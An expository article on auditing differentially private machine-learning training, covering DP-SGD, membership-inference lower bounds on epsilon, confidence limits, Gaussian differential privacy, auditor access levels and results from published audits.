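# Auditing differentially private models without changing how they are trained: black-box access, correlated data and the cost in accuracy

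## What differential privacy promises and what an audit measures

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the result of a computation on personal data can depend on any one record, so that someone who sees the result learns little about whether that record was included. Engineers use it when they train machine-learning models on sensitive data such as medical notes and private messages, because a model trained without it can reveal details of its training examples. The strength of the guarantee is measured by a number, ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

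That value of ε comes from a proof about an algorithm. The proof does not apply to code that departs from the algorithm, and even correct code may leak much less than the proof allows, because the proof covers the worst case. A privacy audit instead uses an experiment to find a lower bound on ε. The auditor guesses from a trained model whether particular examples were in its training data, counts the right and wrong guesses, and calculates how large ε must be, at a stated confidence level, for guesses that accurate to be possible.

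The early audits of private training ran the same training procedure hundreds or thousands of times. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or a customer, can seldom do this. The auditor may get only one finished model and have no say in how the developer trained it. They may also have only black-box access, which means they can see the model's outputs, such as losses or probabilities, but not its parameters or gradients. Methods for this situation are quite different from the early ones, but they use the same definitions and the same inequality between error rates.

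### The definition

Write M for a randomised training algorithm, D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one record, and S for any set of possible results. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In the definition of differential privacy, the datasets are fixed and all the probability comes from the algorithm's randomness (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019, *Gaussian Differential Privacy*). Changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, and then add at most δ to it. δ should be small, preferably less than one divided by the number of records.

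Suppose that training without Alice's record has a 1% chance of producing a model that fits her record unusually well. With ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so adding her record can raise that chance to at most about 1.1%, plus δ. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.72 and the limit is 2.7%. With ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, and 1% multiplied by 2,981 exceeds 100%, so the inequality sets no limit in this direction. The same inequality with the two datasets swapped still does. It says that the chance of *not* fitting her record unusually well, which is 99% without her record, can fall to no less than 99% divided by 2,981, or about 0.03%. So at ε = 8, adding her record can raise the chance of an unusually good fit from 1% to 99.97% without violating the guarantee.

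The parameter ε also limits how often an attacker can be right when guessing that a record was in the training data. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives this limit as e^ε/(e^ε + 1) when the odds beforehand were even and δ = 0. The limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2.

### What counts as one record's difference

The definition does not specify what it means for two datasets to "differ in one record", and researchers use two conventions. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under replacement adjacency (also called substitution or edit), the datasets have the same size, and one record in the first is replaced by a different record in the second. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) use add/remove in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper behind most private training today.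 *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) notes that the literature on random subsampling also uses add/remove, while Dong and colleagues use replacement in their analysis of private training. Several key auditing papers do not state which convention they use, according to a survey by Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*.

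The privacy guarantee depends on whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record or by replacing one. Suppose an algorithm sums vectors of length at most C and adds random noise. Removing one vector moves the sum by at most C, but replacing a vector with its opposite can move it by as much as 2C, which the same noise hides less well. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, an algorithm that satisfies (ε, δ) under add/remove satisfies (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) under replacement. An add/remove guarantee of ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵ becomes ε = 8 at δ ≈ 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. For a particular algorithm, a direct calculation gives a tighter figure.

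In their most extreme test, they also had one record contribute a gradient of the maximum permitted length at every step in which it took part, while its replacement contributed the opposite gradient and all other records contributed nothing. From 25,000 runs per estimate, they obtained lower bounds on ε that were higher than the add/remove ε for the same training settings. This did not indicate a fault, because the bounds lay just under the ε that a replacement analysis gives, which was the right figure to compare them with.

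An auditor who swaps records and finds ε ≥ 5 has therefore not found a violation of a documented ε = 4 if the 4 refers to add/remove. The opposite mismatch hides faults. If the developer states ε = 4 under replacement, the matching add/remove figure is roughly 2. Faulty code could raise the add/remove leakage to 3, and an auditor who inserts and withholds records would still report a result below 4.

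### One step of private training

Models learn by gradient descent. For each training example the computer works out a loss, a number that is large when the model predicts the example badly, and a gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space that would raise the loss fastest. The parameters then move a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) changes how the gradients enter that move. In the version of Abadi and colleagues, one step goes like this:

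1. Sampling. The trainer includes each of the N examples independently with probability q = L/N, so that a batch holds L examples on average.
2. Clipping. The trainer computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch and shortens any gradient longer than C to length exactly C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and a gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is.
3. Noise. The trainer adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, divides by L and updates the parameters.

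Clipping caps how much any example can contribute, and the noise is proportional to that cap. Sampling also helps, because an attacker cannot know which steps used a given example. A program called a privacy accountant then adds up the privacy loss over all steps. For q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues' accounting method yields ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem yields 9.34 for the same training. The ε in a model's documentation is the best upper limit proved so far, and it can fall when the mathematics improves.

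A mistake in any of these operations can break the guarantee. If the code averages the gradients before clipping them, one example with an enormous gradient can determine the whole update, while the noise is only large enough to hide one example's small share of it. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) planted this bug in code with a claimed ε of 1.27 and found a lower bound on ε above 35. They also restricted the random seed to 100 possible values, so that only 100 different noise vectors could occur. They note that a similar fault appeared in a published example of DP-SGD for the JAX software library, which reused a seed for different sets of parameters.

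The most common mistake may be adding the wrong amount of noise. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) found this error in the open-source code for backpropagation clipping. The limit on each example's contribution to the batch average already accounted for the batch size, but the code divided it by the batch size again when setting the noise. This made the noise too small by a factor of the batch size, which was 4,096 in the run they examined. They knew of two earlier privacy projects with very similar errors.

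Sampling faults are harder to catch. The analysis assumes that each example enters each batch independently, but Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the data is shuffled and cut into batches for efficiency. Annamalai and colleagues report that nobody yet has a tight guarantee for shuffled batches, so an accountant's figure for independent sampling does not apply to them. Nasr and colleagues warn that their own bug tests, which examine single steps, would probably miss a biased sampling routine.

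### From guesses to a bound on ε

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training set. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the example is below a chosen threshold τ, because models tend to have lower loss on examples they trained on. In an audit, the example is usually a canary, which the auditor adds to the training data or withholds from it to test whether its presence can be detected. A mislabelled image makes a good canary because a model that never trained on it is unlikely to predict the wrong label.

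The attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it guesses "member" when the canary was in the training data, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of the same guess when the canary was not. In an audit with many training runs, the auditor trains many models with the canary and many without, then estimates each rate as the fraction of models in the corresponding group for which the loss falls below τ.

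The bound now follows from the definition in two lines. Let D be the dataset with the canary and D′ the dataset without it, and let S be the set of all models whose loss on the canary is below τ. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the TPR and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the FPR, so (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

The same argument applied to the guess "non-member" gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / FNR), where FNR = 1 − TPR is the false negative rate. The auditor may use the larger of the two lower bounds.

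Tramèr and colleagues applied this to the code with the faulty noise. Its authors claimed ε = 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a classifier of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on the standard digit dataset and another 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image with a small checkerboard pattern in the corner. With τ = 2.64, the loss fell below the threshold in 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and in 174 of those that had not. So TPR = 4.922%, FPR = 0.174%, and

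ln((0.04922 − 0.00001) / 0.00174) = ln 28.3 ≈ 3.34.

If ε were 0.21, a false positive rate of 0.174% would permit a true positive rate of at most 0.216%. The attack in this example misses the canary 95% of the time, which is poor by everyday standards, but its true positive rate is still far too high relative to its false positive rate for ε to be 0.21. The formula for "non-member" guesses gives a lower bound on ε of only about 0.05 from the same counts, which is why auditors care so much about attacks whose "member" guesses are rarely wrong.

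### Finite trials and the cap

The figure of 3.34 is calculated as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. They are only estimates, and with few trials they can be far off. For example, one true positive and no false positives would give an infinite bound. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, set out the standard correction, which is to replace the observed TPR in the formula with a lower confidence limit and the observed FPR with an upper one.

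The limits come from Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. For k events in T trials, the upper limit is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a probability of only, say, 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or more would have that same probability. Because the method uses the exact binomial distribution, it holds for small counts, where a bell-curve approximation fails. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, then both limits, and therefore the bound computed from them, are right with probability at least 95%. Jagielski and colleagues stress that this confidence covers the randomness of the trials and needs no assumption about the algorithm.

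For the digit classifier, Tramèr and colleagues required far more than 95% confidence. At an error probability below 10⁻¹⁰, the counts of 4,922 and 174 become limits of 4,491 and 274 per 100,000, and the bound on ε drops from 3.34 to 2.79, still more than ten times the claimed 0.21. They add that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject ε = 0.21 at 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one graphics processor.

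Confidence limits also put a ceiling on what an audit can report, however good the attack. Take 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without, and let every guess be right. Zero false positives in 1,000 trials do not show that the false positive rate is zero. The upper limit p is the rate at which a run of 1,000 trials without a false positive has a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.00368.

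By the same reasoning, the TPR is at least 1 − 0.00368 = 0.99632. The bound is then ln(0.99631 / 0.00368) ≈ 5.6. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives the same figure for 1,000 trials. A model trained without any privacy protection, for which the true ε is infinite, would also get 5.6. Jagielski and colleagues find a ceiling of 4.54 with 500 trials on each side and 99% confidence.

The largest ε an audit can demonstrate grows slowly with the number of trials. At 95% confidence it is close to ln T − 1.3 for T trials on each side, so training ten times as many models adds only 2.3. With a hundred trials on each side, an audit cannot show more than 3.3. To refute a claim of ε = 8, an auditor needs about 11,000 on each side and no mistakes. Training that many large models is infeasible, so researchers looked for bounds from a single training run, where many canaries in one model take the place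 of many models.

If an auditor tries every threshold and reports the best one on the same data, the stated confidence no longer holds, because the choice reflects noise as well as real signal. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by training 26,000 models to choose the canary and another 2,000 to choose the threshold, then discarding them all. Nasr and colleagues concede that reusing the data is common and makes the bound technically invalid, but they do it anyway. Annamalai and colleagues found published audits that reported no confidence intervals.

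### Trade-off functions and Gaussian differential privacy

An (ε, δ) pair describes DP-SGD's protection rather crudely. A fuller description gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack can achieve at each false positive rate α. Dong and colleagues call this the trade-off function. They call an algorithm f-differentially private if its trade-off function stays on or above a given curve f for every pair of adjacent datasets. A higher curve means that the attacker makes more errors, so there is more privacy.

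The most important family of curves comes from μ-Gaussian differential privacy. An algorithm satisfies this definition if telling adjacent datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling whether a single number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The curve is f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can keep both error rates to about 7%.

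The table lists μ alongside ε. Its first three columns come from Kulynych and Honkela, and the last column follows from the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, given μ | Highest TPR at 1% FPR, given only (ε, δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 20% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | over 99.9% |

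The pair (4.4, 10⁻⁵) holds for the algorithm at μ = 1, but on its own it does not rule out an attack nearly nine times as successful as any that exists. The table also shows how ε depends on the definition of adjacency. Replacing a record counts as two add/remove changes and doubles μ, so at the same δ, the same noise gives ε = 4.4 under add/remove and ε = 10 under replacement.

DP-SGD does not match a Gaussian curve exactly, because of the random sampling, but it comes close in practice. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, measured the fit for a large image classifier and found almost no loss from summarising its protection by μ alone. They also warn against comparing ε values at different δ, because a realistic algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at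 δ = 10⁻⁵.

For auditors the gain is statistical. Any attack with error rates FPR and FNR implies

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

and upper confidence limits for the two rates go into this formula just as before. Nasr and colleagues give an example with μ ≈ 0.25, which corresponds to ε = 1. An attack with an FPR of 23% and a TPR of 31% yields a bound of only 0.3 from the basic inequality, even with unlimited trials. The Gaussian formula turns the same two rates into μ ≈ 0.24, almost the true value.

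Estimating μ first also raises the largest ε an audit can report. A thousand perfect guesses on each side give μ ≥ 5.36, which converts to an ε of about 36 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.6 from the basic inequality. Error rates at one threshold are enough to refute a claimed μ, but converting the result to ε assumes that the whole trade-off curve is Gaussian, including the region of very rare errors that no auditor has observed. When two audits report very different ε from similar guesses, this assumption is one of the first things to check.

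### What high and low bounds can show

Auditors use these tools for two purposes. An implementation audit tests whether training code keeps its privacy guarantee on any data, so the auditor can choose the most revealing canary. A model audit measures how much one model leaks about one dataset, and an artificial canary may be a poor guide to how much that model leaks about ordinary records.

In both cases, an audit can give strong evidence against privacy but only weak evidence for it. The guarantee covers every pair of adjacent datasets and every attack, so a single pair and attack that exceed the limit refute it, at the stated confidence level and provided that the audit and the guarantee define adjacency the same way. This happened with the digit classifier, whose authors accepted the finding. A low bound may reflect good privacy, but it may also result from a weak attack, a badly chosen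 canary, too few trials or too narrow a view of the model. Tramèr and colleagues note that if their own canary had failed to expose the bug, that would not have confirmed that the model was private. Jagielski and colleagues think it hopeless to measure privacy definitively by experiment, because nobody can anticipate all future attacks.

An audit's confidence level limits the chance of flagging sound code as faulty, but not the chance of passing faulty code, which depends on how powerful the attack is. Annamalai and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they write, in one passage, that a failed refutation can assure programmers and their clients, at some level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. In one test, Nasr and colleagues planted a bug that shrank the noise until the true ε was 2.17, against a claim of 1.27, and the audits that worked directly with (ε, δ) reported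 no violation. The Gaussian version of the audit caught the same fault when the true ε was only about 1.6.

Annamalai and colleagues say elsewhere that an audit is not much use for finding bugs if it passes code with twice the permitted leakage. This suggests a way to make a low bound more informative. The auditor can deliberately add a fault to the code and run the same audit again. If the audit detects the fault, the low bound on the original code is evidence against faults of that kind and size.

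## What the auditor may see and change

Two auditors who test the same training code at the same claimed ε can report very different lower bounds if one can see or control more of the training. Audits differ mainly in what the auditor can see and choose, how many models the auditor can train, and whether the aim is to test the code or to measure one model.

### How audits differ

With the most access, the auditor reads the model's parameters after each noisy update in training, which most papers call white-box access. With less access, the auditor sees only the finished model's parameters, and with the least, only its outputs. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Pradhan and colleagues use "hidden-state" for an auditor that sees only the final model but may still interfere during training, and "black-box" for one that inserts examples before training and then observes how the finished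 model responds to them. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, call their auditor black-box even though it receives the final parameters, which it uses only to calculate a loss.

An auditor may also choose the canary, the rest of the dataset, the network's architecture, its starting weights, or hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size. Some auditors also set the canary's gradient. All of these are fair tests of the guarantee, because the proof for DP-SGD covers every dataset, every starting point and every gradient up to the clipping limit. But an outsider seldom has such powers, and a bound that depends on them can be much higher than anything an attacker could achieve against an ordinary model. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each power adds to the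 bound by running six attacks of increasing strength.

The number of training runs varies even more, from two to 200,000 in the multi-run audits below. A one-run audit randomly includes or excludes many canaries in a single run, and a post-hoc audit tests a finished model as it is.

Finally, audits differ in whether they test the code or a trained model. An implementation audit tests only the code, so the auditor doesn't need the real data. Liu and Xiong, for example, train a two-layer network on random vectors with random labels, and the network doesn't have to be useful for anything else. A model audit has to include canaries among the real training data, which can make the model less accurate, and the model must still be useful afterwards. Neither audit can replace the other. Code that passes on a toy network may still fail in a production run that uses parts of the software the test didn't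 run, and a model trained with faulty code may leak little if its data are easy to learn.

Liu and Xiong list four restrictions for an auditor in a realistic position:

- The auditor does not change the implementation. This rules out rewriting gradients or ignoring the updates from ordinary examples.
- The training configuration is normal, with no special starting weights and no learning rate or batch size picked to help the audit.
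- Access is black-box.
- The auditor sees only the final model.

The list does not restrict the data. Liu and Xiong's auditor sends the trainer a dataset and specifies the architecture before training begins. A regulator who arrives after a model's release can't supply the training data or specify the architecture.

| Audit | What the auditor sees | What the auditor chooses | Training runs | Target | Restrictions broken |
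|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues (2021), weakest attack | Final outputs | Nothing; the canary is a random example | 1,000 | Implementation | None |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Final outputs | Canary | 200,000 | Implementation | None |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Final outputs | Canary, in up to eight copies; starting weights in the strongest version | 1,000 | Implementation | Normal configuration, when the start is fixed |
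| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | Loss of the final model | Canary, starting weights, batch size | 200 | Implementation | Normal configuration |
| Pradhan and colleagues, gradient canary | Final parameters | The canary's gradient at every step | 2,500 | Implementation | No change to the implementation; black-box access |
| Nasr and colleagues (2023), strongest attack | Every step | The canary's gradient at every step | 2 | Implementation | All except normal configuration |
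| Nasr and colleagues (2021), strongest attack | Every step | The canary's gradient and the whole dataset | 1,000 or more | Implementation | All four |
| One-run audit of Liu and Xiong | Final outputs | Canaries; for implementation audits, also the dataset and architecture | 1 | Either | None intended |
| Post-hoc audit | Final outputs | Nothing before or during training | None beyond the model's own | One model | None |

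Multi-run audits all test the implementation, because they retrain the model for each run. They measure what the training procedure does on a given dataset, and the models they train may not include the one a company has released.

In the last column, the strongest attack of 2021 breaks even the rule about normal configuration because it assumes a learning rate of zero at every step that does not include the canary, as Pradhan and colleagues point out. The entry "None intended" for Liu and Xiong follows their own description of their method. But their version for model audits adds an output layer to the network and a second term to the training loss, so the developer has to agree to train the model differently. The first restriction, taken literally, does not allow that.

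### Why hiding the intermediate steps matters

Suppose a model is trained for 100 steps, each using the whole dataset and adding noise of standard deviation 5C, where C is the clipping limit. The canary contributes a gradient of length C in the same known direction every time. An auditor who sees each step can measure the update along that direction. The measurement averages C if the canary is present and 0 if it is absent, with a standard deviation of 5C, so a single step gives μ = 0.2, which is almost no evidence. Under Gaussian differential privacy, the μ values from separate steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 100 steps give μ = √(100 × 0.2²) = 2, which corresponds to ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

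The auditor thus gets a hundred readings from each run, instead of the one that a final-model audit would give. Nasr and colleagues (2023) used this to reduce the number of training runs from thousands to two and still obtained bounds close to the theoretical ε on ordinary datasets.

In this idealised case, however, an auditor who sees only the final parameters loses no evidence about the canary. The canary has pushed the model a total of 100C in the known direction, and the accumulated noise has standard deviation 5C × √100 = 50C, so the ratio is again 2. The auditor needs more runs to measure this ratio.

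In real training, a canary that is an ordinary example does not push in one direction throughout, because its gradient turns and usually shrinks as the model learns it. The canary's effect on the model also changes the gradients of the other examples, which can push the model back. And an auditor with black-box access measures a loss, which depends on all the parameters at once, rather than movement along the best direction. The results of Pradhan and colleagues fit this account. Their gradient canaries, which push in a fixed direction at full length, gave strong audits from the final model alone, while canaries made from input examples became less effective in the later steps of training. Nasr and colleagues (2021) likewise found that access to the final model was almost as good as access to every intermediate one. So in practice, losing control over the gradients may weaken an audit more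 than losing access to the intermediate steps.

Hiding the intermediate models may or may not give real protection. The accountant adds up the privacy loss as if the trainer published every intermediate model, because nobody knows how to analyse only the final model for deep networks in general. For convex problems, where every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, such an analysis exists and gives a much stronger guarantee. For neural networks, Annamalai and De Cristofaro describe evidence in both directions. One audit of DP-SGD with random sampling let the auditor insert gradients but see only the final model, and its lower bounds on ε were well below the theoretical value. Other work showed that the step-by-step analysis is tight for some non-convex losses even when the intermediate models are hidden. A developer therefore cannot claim a smaller ε just because the intermediate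 models stayed private.

### What the multi-run audits measured

A common canary is an image with a small white square added in the corner and its label changed, which produces a large gradient. Jagielski and colleagues began with the problem that clipping removes most of this advantage. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this canary gave a bound of at most 0.11 even when the trainer clipped gradients but added no noise, a setting in which theory gives no finite ε.

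They looked for a canary whose gradient would stand out after clipping. They placed it along the direction in which the training inputs vary least and gave it the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They inserted one, two, four or eight copies and divided the resulting lower bound on ε by the number of copies. For a two-layer network trained on shopping records at a claimed ε of 4, this gave a bound of 0.46 at 99% confidence, using 500 models trained with the canary and 500 without. Membership inference on ordinary records gave 0.04.

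The starting weights mattered at least as much. Training normally begins from random weights, which also help hide the canary, although the privacy analysis does not account for this. On Fashion-MNIST with a claimed ε of 4 and a clipping limit of 1, the bound was 0.75 when every model started from the same weights and 0.20 when the starting weights were random. With no noise, the fixed start let the auditor guess perfectly and reach the statistical ceiling of 4.54, while the random start gave a bound of only 0.42. An audit with random starting weights can therefore give a low bound even for a model with no formal privacy protection.

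In the first of six attacks tested by Nasr and colleagues (2021), the auditor can only query the finished model through a programming interface and uses a random example as the canary. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a claimed ε of 4, this attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which gave a lower bound on ε of 0.31. Much of the shortfall is statistical. Taken at face value, the two rates would give ln(0.017/0.002) ≈ 2.1, but the 1,000 trials produced only about two false positives, and the confidence limits have to allow for several more. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the attack did little better than chance. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the digits are so alike that adding or removing one hardly changes the model.

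The next attack replaces the random example with one designed to be conspicuous. The auditor trains several models with the trainer's hyperparameters and alters an image until those models have a high loss on it. This raised the lower bounds on all three datasets to within roughly a factor of ten of the theoretical ε, while still obeying all four of Liu and Xiong's restrictions. The stronger attacks relax these restrictions by giving the auditor more power at each step. The auditor first sees the intermediate models, then can also replace the canary during training, then write its gradient directly, and finally choose the entire dataset. When the auditor had all of these powers, the lower bound matched the theoretical ε.

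Before that result, better accounting had repeatedly lowered the ε that researchers could prove for the same DP-SGD training. The match means that this provable ε cannot go much lower without new assumptions about what the attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues (2023) then showed that the worst case does not need an artificial dataset. Their bounds came close to the theoretical ε on several ordinary datasets, provided that the auditor could see every update and insert gradients. Earlier researchers had suggested that leakage depends on the dataset, but Nasr and colleagues attribute most of that variation to weak attacks. With black-box access alone, their bound on CIFAR-10 was only about 1.6 at a claimed ε of 8. Annamalai and De Cristofaro compare their own results with that bound.

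Annamalai and De Cristofaro improved on it by choosing the starting weights. They trained a model without privacy on half of the data, then trained every private model from those weights on the other half. Ordinary examples produce small gradients in a model that already does the task well, so the canary's gradient stands out. On MNIST, five rounds of this preparation cut the average gradient length in the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51, while the bound rose from 3.41 to 6.48. The canary was a blank image. The table gives their average bounds over five repetitions for models that all started from the same random weights and for models that started from the prepared weights.

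| Claimed ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, prepared start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, prepared start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

The two figures that other papers quote most, 6.48 and 4.96, are therefore for a claimed ε of 10. The paper describes them as results on the full datasets, but the private training used 30,000 digits and 25,000 photographs, half of each training set. With only 1,000 records, the bounds were 7.21 and 6.95. The method showed very little at a claimed ε of 1 or 2, where a guarantee matters most.

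These figures also depend on the statistical method. Each audit trained only 100 models with the canary and 100 without, so the researchers could get bounds above 3.3 only by estimating μ and converting it to ε. They also chose the threshold from the same observations they used for the bound, which they admit is not strictly valid.

A second experiment suggests that this may matter. The researchers retrained only the last layer of a large pre-trained network, with 1,000 models per audit, and got average bounds close to the claimed ε. The paper's introduction gives the average at ε = 10 as 8.30, but its results section gives 9.33. At claimed values of 1, 2 and 4, the highest bounds from five repetitions were 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28, all above the claimed ε. The researchers attribute the excess to random variation. But a 95% lower bound should exceed the true value in at most one repetition in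 twenty on average, and here at least three of the twenty bounds exceeded it.

Preparing the starting weights breaks the rule about normal configuration. So does using the whole dataset in every step, which makes the Gaussian formula easier to apply. Prepared weights can also arise in practice, because many developers fine-tune a public pre-trained model on private data, and whoever supplied that model chose the starting weights. Each audit used small networks and took 16 hours of graphics-processor time on MNIST and 50 hours on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 models reached only about 50% accuracy, while the best private models of the time reached about 80%.

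### Measuring Rényi divergence directly

A threshold throws away information, because it reduces each loss to a yes or a no. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, use the losses themselves. Their target is Rényi differential privacy, a version of the guarantee that many privacy accountants use internally. If P and Q are the distributions of results with and without the canary, the Rényi divergence of order α is

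D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

Here α is the order and no longer a false positive rate. The formula averages the likelihood ratio raised to the power α, so a higher order gives more weight to rare but very revealing outcomes. The guarantee sets a limit on this divergence that holds for every pair of adjacent datasets. For an algorithm with μ-Gaussian differential privacy, the limit is αμ²/2. When μ = 2, the limit is 2.5 at order 1.25 and 4 at order 2.

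The auditor collects 500 losses from models trained with the canary and 500 from models trained without it. A small neural network then learns to score the losses to maximize a certain difference between the two groups, and the largest value it reaches estimates the divergence. The rest of the set-up, including the prepared starting weights, follows Annamalai and De Cristofaro, so this audit also breaks the rule about normal configuration.

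At order 1.25, the new method gave higher estimates than the earlier one in every case. With a limit of 2.5, its estimates were 2.24 on MNIST and 2.25 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.26 and 1.54. At order 2, the new method lost its advantage as the privacy protection weakened. With a limit of 10, it gave 2.65 and 2.75, while the earlier method gave 5.32 and 6.61. Kim and colleagues kept to orders of 2 and below because their kind of estimator becomes inaccurate at higher orders.

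None of these estimates is yet a lower bound at a stated confidence level. The paper proves that an auditor who accepts an error probability β should subtract ln(1/β)/(α − 1) from the estimate. For 95% confidence, that correction is 12.0 at order 1.25 and 3.0 at order 2, while the method's highest estimates were 4.6 and 2.8 respectively. The published figures appear to omit the correction, which would bring even these estimates below zero. The paper also derives a confidence interval that narrows as the number of models grows, so the approach could still produce usable bounds with more models. For now, it is more useful as evidence that threshold audits waste information than as a tool for refuting a developer's claim.

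### How training settings change the strength of an audit

Two training runs with the same ε can differ in how easily an auditor detects a canary if they use different clipping limits C. The noise in each step has standard deviation σC. Clipping doesn't change a canary's gradient if its length g is at most C, so the ratio of signal to noise is g/(σC). With g = 1 and σ = 5, the ratio is 0.2 when C = 1 and 0.02 when C = 10. The accountant reports the same ε in both cases because it calculates ε for a gradient of length C, for which the ratio is always 1/σ.

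Pradhan and colleagues tested this under replacement adjacency. They fine-tuned the last layer of a pre-trained image model on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, training 2,500 models for each estimate, half with a target record and half with a canary in its place. As C increased, audits became weaker when the canary was an image optimised for the purpose or a natural image picked from other data. Audits with mislabelled images weakened less, probably because a model never fits a wrong label well, so the gradient stays large. Audits with gradient canaries hardly changed.

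The number of steps had a similar effect. With more steps and the same total ε, each step needs more noise. The team compared 500 steps with 2,500 when each example had a one-in-sixteen chance of entering a batch. Between the steps that include the canary, noise accumulates and obscures the canary's contribution. The optimised and natural images gave fairly strong audits at 500 steps. At 2,500 they lost their effect late in training, although the model had seen the canary about five times as often. Lower sampling rates weakened every kind of canary, especially those made from input examples. Changing the learning rate also made audits with input examples less effective.

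The paper warns that an audit may underestimate the leakage when the developer keeps the real hyperparameters confidential, because the auditor designs a canary with particular hyperparameters in mind.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro also got tighter audits with C = 0.1 or 1 than with C = 10. In their case, this was partly because the noise at C = 10 damaged the training itself. At ε = 1 on MNIST, accuracy was 85.6% with C = 10 and 97.2% with C = 1.

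Jagielski and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. With the usual random starting weights on Fashion-MNIST and a claimed ε of 4, lowering C from 2 to 0.5 cut their bound from 0.54 to 0.08. The random start is a likely explanation. A smaller C shrinks the canary's total effect on the model but not the spread of the starting weights, so the canary becomes harder to detect. Two of their results support this. The bound also fell when the trainer added no noise, from 0.79 to 0.10, so noise cannot be the cause. With a fixed start at ε = 4, the bound rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.89.

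All of those models had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%, so their accuracy did not reveal the difference. A developer could unintentionally choose settings that lower the result of a black-box audit without changing ε. Comparing two developers' empirical bounds is therefore a fair way to decide which one protects its data better only if their training settings match.

### A published claim that an audit refuted

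Restricted audits can still catch serious faults, as the digit classifier with the claimed ε of 0.21 showed. Ordinary DP-SGD clips each example's finished gradient. This classifier was trained with backpropagation clipping, which instead clips the input to each layer to length C₁ and the error signal that comes back through the layer to length C₂. An example's gradient for that layer is then at most C₁ · C₂ long. The reported accuracy on MNIST was 98.9% at ε = 0.21, a result that Tramèr and colleagues describe as better than the state of the art by a factor of 30.

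Tramèr and colleagues met all four of Liu and Xiong's restrictions, because they ran the official code with the published settings and used only the final model's loss on their canary. But they had ample computing time, running eight graphics processors for 50 hours. The noise was also thousands of times too small, and an audit of the same design could easily have missed noise that was half the required size.

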